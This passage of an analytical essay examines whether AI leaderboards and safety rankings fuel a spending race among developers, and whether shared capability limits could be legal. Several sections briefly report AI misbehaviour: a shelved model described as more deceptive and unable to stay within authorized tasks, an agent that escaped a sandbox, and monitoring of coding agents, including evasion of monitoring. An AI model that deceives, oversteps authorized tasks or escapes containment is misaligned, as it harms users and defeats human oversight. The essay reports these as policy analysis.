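In the middle range, each firm will hold back only if it believes the other will too. That belief is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden before release, because a firm can race unnoticed. If they stay hidden for six months and *g* is 0.5, the firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Firms are therefore more likely to hold back when they can see what their rivals can do, which is a point in favor of public measurement. But leaderboards mostly cover released models, so they would usually reveal such a lead too late.

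### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. It paired participants recruited online as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 more units of the game's currency. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units.

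A winner could still lose all their earnings, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds would face a 40% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The better-known findings came from a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Because researchers can look for many patterns in such data, some will appear by chance.

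The strongest pattern was imitation. In the most detailed analyses, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%. But this may partly be because some pairs are more reckless than others. In the analysis registered in advance, which allows for such differences, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

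The finding in the paper's title is shakier. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Even then, the result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were *ahead* were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how carefully people would have behaved without one. Nor did it involve budgets, employees or customers. It does suggest a useful test of leaderboards, since all the players could see each other's progress. If half of the pairs couldn't, any difference between the two groups would show what a public score does to caution. (Han's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI and also grades developers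 on safety.)

### What do developers spend on safety?

The Future of Life Institute surveyed developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety team. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research topics but did not say how many people worked on them.

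OpenAI's answers include two sums of money, but neither is a safety budget. One is $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. The other is a pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, to invest at least $1 billion within a year. One billion dollars is 2% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing power in 2026. But the pledge is part of a larger commitment that also covers health and curing disease, so only some of the money will go to making AI safer.

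The 5% in Gan's model is an assumption, and nothing in the survey supports or contradicts it. Applied to OpenAI's $50 billion, it would come to $2.5 billion a year.

Even full accounts might not show how much developers spend on safety, because much safety work is also ordinary product work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests uses the same methods as training it to be helpful. OpenAI uses one of its strongest models to monitor its internal coding agents for misbehavior. An accountant could count the computing power for this as a safety cost or as a normal cost of running agents, and the choice could change the safety budget considerably.

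### Weaker promises, but also delayed releases

The best evidence that rivalry affects safety is that developers have weakened their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make their precautions depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers described the principle as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices."

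This resembles the matching rule from the tuition model, except that developers match each other's lack of caution. It could become a reinforcing loop if each developer relaxed its standards because another had. But a developer can drop a pledge to pause without cutting its safety budget, and could even hire more safety researchers at the same time. The institute also doesn't indicate that leaderboards were the reason. A developer worried about losing customers or investors would have the same motive to avoid pausing alone.

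Some developers have given up time or points for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

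That decision counts against the idea that developers always release as fast as they can. It is less clear that OpenAI put safety ahead of its commercial interests. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorized, so releasing the model could have hurt OpenAI's business too. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

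This is a clearer example, because the developer accepted a lower score for a safety reason and said so. But the lower score may have done little commercial harm. Few ordinary customers need a model to attack computers, and according to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes in early December. Removing data may also be cheap. The care a developer takes and the amount it spends on safety can therefore each increase without much change in the other.

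Two cases are enough to disprove the claim that competition always overrides safety, but not to show what happens on average, especially since outsiders rarely hear when a developer shortens or skips a test.

### Does ranking safety make developers spend more on it?

If developers care about their place in public rankings, ranking them on safety might lead them to compete on it. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, in which independent experts grade developers from A to F. The table shows grades from three of those editions. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

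| Developer | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

The top grades are higher than in 2024, but the latest edition doesn't suggest that developers are competing to be safest. Of the eight developers graded in both of the last two editions, one improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. Part of the decline could come from changes to the index, which added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. The experts also decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

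A developer can improve its grade without spending much. Answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, and so is publishing a clear policy for employees who report wrongdoing. Five leading developers answered the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Their answers gave the public more information about their safety work but didn't show that they were doing more of it. In 2026 five of nine developers answered. xAI, which had answered before, did not, and its grade fell to an F, although reviewers also criticized it for serious harms involving its Grok chatbot.

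The indicators do not include total safety spending. Four of them are scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer could also look safer by tuning for those benchmarks. One reviewer considers those tests a check of "basic functionality," and several noted that developers with good scores had still released products linked to serious harm.

Meta is the developer most likely to have responded to its grade. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the index after publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more evaluations, and the evaluations at least must have cost money. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, and other developers updated their frameworks at the same time, so Meta may have been preparing for regulators rather than trying to improve its rank.

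Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a longer record, although it scores what developers disclose rather than how safe they are. The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest score was 54 and the lowest was 12. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, hoped the scores would motivate developers to improve.

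| Edition | Developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The hope seemed justified at first. The average score rose by 21 points in the second edition, which *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes as a six-month follow-up using the same 100 indicators. The group of developers had changed, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but a rise that large suggests scoring can change disclosure quickly. Six months is short for a major change in budgets, and some indicators, such as whether a developer reveals what it pays the people who label its data, require only releasing information the developer already has.

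*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score then fell 18 points to 40. Some of the drop reflects stricter marking, since the researchers had added new indicators and made several old ones harder, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But the change varied by developer, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The researchers concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it, not on industry-wide incentives.

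A safety ranking may also lack the reward that makes other rankings powerful, since neither index provides evidence that a better grade brings a developer more customers. Anthropic has the highest grade in all three editions in the table but still weakened its pledge to pause. To find out whether the index affects spending, the institute would need the same developers to answer its question about staff numbers over several editions.

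## What would stop the escalation?

A limit that applied to all AI developers would be the surest way to stop a spending race among them. But such a limit is hard to design, and developers that agreed on one among themselves might break American antitrust law. A developer that ignores one leaderboard can compete on another. Better leaderboards would mainly discourage spending on very small gains in score.

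These three approaches act on different loops in the tuition model. A competitor that ignores the ranking removes its own balancing loop, B1 or B2. Changing the ranking can weaken R1 and R2, in which success attracts more resources. A common limit stops B1 and B2 together, because nobody can respond to a rival's move by exceeding it.

### Leaving a leaderboard

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI had created this version in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping it.

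One is that the test often rejects correct answers. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, all of which an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. To pass one problem, a model had to give a new function a particular name that wasn't in the instructions. A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so OpenAI was leaving a leaderboard on which scores had little room left to rise.

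The other reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

The contest then moved to SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended and where scores had much more room to improve. In the data that *SOTA or Luck?* analyzes, the best score was 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 44.3% on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI also promised to keep investing in privately written tests, including ones that trained reviewers grade, an approach it calls "resource-intensive." Its spending on evaluation may therefore have risen, and its spending on computing power was set to roughly triple in 2026.

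The old leaderboard also survived. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists it, much as U.S. News kept ranking Reed College.

Developers can also stay on Arena and put little effort into it, but that probably saves them very little. According to Arena, Cohere tested more versions there than OpenAI or xAI. Yet Cohere spends far less than either, so effort on Arena is evidently a poor guide to total spending.

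A developer that releases no model has no leaderboard rank to defend, but it may still seek billions of dollars. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a model.

OpenAI came closer to an exit in September 2026, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost." The pause may not have saved much money, since OpenAI still had to pay for computing contracts and serve customers. It was also temporary, and one company's exit may not stop a race among several.

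### Changing what the ranking rewards

Pavlov and Katsamakas end their tuition study with six recommendations, none of which they simulated. Five concern rankings or how students and colleges find each other. The AI counterparts in the table are inferences.

| Recommendation for colleges | Loops it should weaken, according to Pavlov and Katsamakas | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Make rewards depend less on rank | R1 and R2 | Tiers in place of exact ranks |
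| Make quality less uncertain | B1 and B2 | Tests based on a customer's own work |
| Add a category for good value | None; it creates a parallel competition | Cost per task beside the score |
| Give credit for collaboration | The competition loops in general | No close counterpart |
| Assign students to colleges at random | R1 and R2 | Tools that match customers to models |

The proposals that weaken R1 and R2 wouldn't stop construction in the tuition model, because the matching rule ignores rank. Real college presidents, however, might stop building once it no longer brought in applicants. Similarly, AI developers would respond to smaller rewards only if they were spending to win those rewards.

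If customers were assigned AI models at random, developers would also have little reason to improve them. Artificial Analysis offers a less drastic alternative, a tool that recommends models based on how much a customer cares about intelligence, speed and cost. Customers who use it have less reason to care which model ranks first overall.

The company also lets customers build their own benchmarks, which should make quality less uncertain. An accounting firm that tests ten models on its own accounts can ignore the public ranking. Tuning every model before the test, as Chen and colleagues propose, would make public scores more informative too. But better information might not slow the race. In Raman and colleagues' contest, sharper judges make a small lead more valuable, so developers have more reason to overtake each other, though they would at least have to do it with better models.

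Collaboration does little to raise a developer's rank on the main leaderboards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Neither moved up the Arena rankings as a result. If a leaderboard gave credit for such work, or for sharing the computing power that safety tests require, developers might duplicate less safety work. The savings would be small compared with what they spend on capability.

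### Treating near-ties as ties

If ten equally good models take the same test, one of them will come first by luck, and its score will overstate how good it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks and proposes grouping models into tiers when the data can't separate them.

The method simulates slightly different versions of the test and ranks all the models on each one. For SWE-bench Verified, it runs 5,000 simulations, each using 268 tasks drawn at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed. Each model then gets a range of places that covers at least 80% of its results. Starting from the top, the method puts models in the same tier as long as all their ranges share at least one place.

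On SWE-bench Verified, two models tied for first with 79.2%. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the simulations, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Luck accounts for an estimated 0.9 points of the leaders' score. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

Several models shared the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The table shows four of the 14.

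| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Models in the top tier | Points of the top score due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 19 | 3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 13 | 0.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 1 | 0.2 |

Longer tests help, but they get expensive. Halving the effect of luck on the winning score takes about four times as many tasks.

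If SWE-bench Verified published only tiers, a developer would gain nothing by spending money to move from fifth place to first within the same tier. That should reduce benchmark-specific tuning, which can change the ranking when models are nearly tied. It would reduce overall spending much less, because the reward for a slightly higher rank already seems small.

Tiers could also make some developers more ambitious. *SOTA or Luck?* advises developers who claim a record to lead by more than luck would likely produce. A developer that had been content with a lead of 0.2 points might then try for two points. In the tuition model, costs rise when College B becomes more ambitious in a similar way. Whether AI developers would do this or settle for a tie probably depends on how much the larger lead would cost.

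### Does showing the cost reduce spending?

Pavlov and Katsamakas suggest a separate ranking for "value colleges," which would offer a good education with fewer amenities. They cite a survey in which about 40% of students were open to such a college if it cost less. The separate ranking wouldn't remove any of the loops, but it would give some colleges a reason not to compete on facilities.

AI already has something like this. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's intelligence score and average cost per task, plots the two against each other, and draws a line through the models that offer the best combinations. Suppose Model A scores 60 at $2 a task, B scores 55 at 40 cents, and C scores 50 at 60 cents. A and B are on the line because A has the highest score and B has the lowest cost. C is not, because B scores higher and costs less. A model can therefore do well on the chart without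 having the highest score, which suits a market where most customers don't buy the top model.

But the chart shows only the customer's bill, so a developer could spend $5 billion training a model that costs customers 10 cents a task, and the model would look like a bargain. The developer could also sell the model at a loss and let its investors pay the difference. Either way, it could improve its position on the chart by spending more.

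Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce total spending either. If the cost of a task halves and customers run three times as many tasks, their total bill rises by 50%. If demand for tokens grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the industry would have to cut its cost per token by 90% every year to meet that demand without spending more.

A cost column thus rewards efficiency, which is useful, but it can't be expected to lower total spending. A column showing what each developer spent on research and training would come closer to doing so, but developers rarely disclose these figures and could easily assign one model's costs to another.

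### What happened when colleges acted together

The sixth recommendation is to let colleges coordinate. Pavlov and Katsamakas write that the US Department of Justice could reconsider its 1991 "ruling" against coordination between universities. The "ruling" was a legal settlement about financial aid. The Ivy League universities and MIT had been meeting every year to agree on how much aid to offer students admitted by more than one of them. The department sued them in 1991. The eight Ivy League universities agreed to stop, while MIT fought the case, won a partial victory on appeal in 1993 and then settled.

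The meetings had limited one kind of competition by keeping the colleges from outbidding each other for the same student. They had also prevented some students from getting a better offer, which is why the department objected. An agreement to build fewer dormitories would raise different questions, which the settlement didn't decide.

Congress partly restored coordination in 1994 with an antitrust exemption. Colleges that admitted students without considering their ability to pay could agree on common principles for awarding aid. The exemption didn't cover spending on facilities, and tuition kept rising faster than inflation. It expired in 2022. That year, former students sued more than a dozen universities, alleging that some had considered applicants' wealth and so had never qualified for the exemption. Many later paid to settle. Institutions that rely on an exemption can therefore still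 be sued if they don't meet its exact terms.

### Could AI developers legally slow down together?

American antitrust law restricts AI developers in the same way. Courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output, even if the competitors had good intentions. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these rules to four ways of pausing AI development that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

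| How the pause works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides independently | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign an agreement to pause when a model fails a safety test | High, because a court could treat it as a restriction on output |
| Each developer hires the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Uncertain; it could still restrict output, but an independent auditor helps the developers' case |
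| A law requires the pause | None |

By the same reasoning, an agreement to buy fewer chips would be the most direct way to end a spending race, but also among the riskiest legally. An agreement only to stay off a leaderboard would restrict competition less, since developers could keep selling whatever they liked, but it would also save them much less money.

The question became urgent in 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that the workers wanted Washington's help with a plan to slow AI development. By September, executives were asking governments and even rivals to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An antitrust lawsuit that month alleged that four developers had coordinated a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to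 Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

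These critics have a point, since a joint slowdown would benefit the developers already in the lead. A limit that kept everyone roughly in place would spare the leaders the cost of defending their positions and make it harder for a newcomer to overtake them.

Most of the antitrust specialists consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One suggested that a developer could request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department comments on a plan in advance. Another thought the government should simply regulate AI. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may be true of sharing test results, but sharing them wouldn't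 limit anyone's spending.

### A shared limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

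A limit like this would interrupt the matching rule. Suppose two developers both start at 100 on a capability scale, take turns aiming to beat the other by 5%, and may not exceed 130. After five moves, the leader is at about 128. The sixth move would reach 134 but has to stop at 130, the other developer catches up, and the race stops. If the limit later rises to 150, the race starts again.

The limit needs a scale, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The scale is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

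loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on private computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1.

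### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most basic limitation is that loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table shows four OpenAI models. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports the figures attributed to Kaplan. The last column is Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

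| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.90, the rule would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index.

Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure by changing how they set up training or format the test. For example, a developer might leave some computer code out of the first stage of training and teach it to the model later. The measured loss on code would look worse, which would help a developer close to the limit. With leaderboards, the usual problem is the opposite, that developers try to make their models look better than they are.

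Finally, a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path." Developers could also move their money from one stage of training to another without reducing their total spending.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight models trained to reason, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the rate of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading developers, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under the limit. Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over to them. The slowdown could also be smaller, because developers who couldn't improve the first stage of training would have more money for the later ones.

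The scale could even become a leaderboard. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. A rival that followed the matching rule would want this information. For now, developers can't rank themselves by loss because each one measures it on its own private code. A common test would make a shared limit much easier to enforce, but it would also show who was ahead.

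Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's reply also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, an idea OpenAI's two essays don't mention. Several measures would be harder to game than one, and outsiders could check them.

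None of these proposals directly limits spending. A developer that had reached the limit on capability could still buy chips to serve more customers, make its models cheaper to run, or prepare for the next increase in the limit. It would also have a new reason to spend on monitoring its models, because better monitoring could earn it permission to make them more capable.
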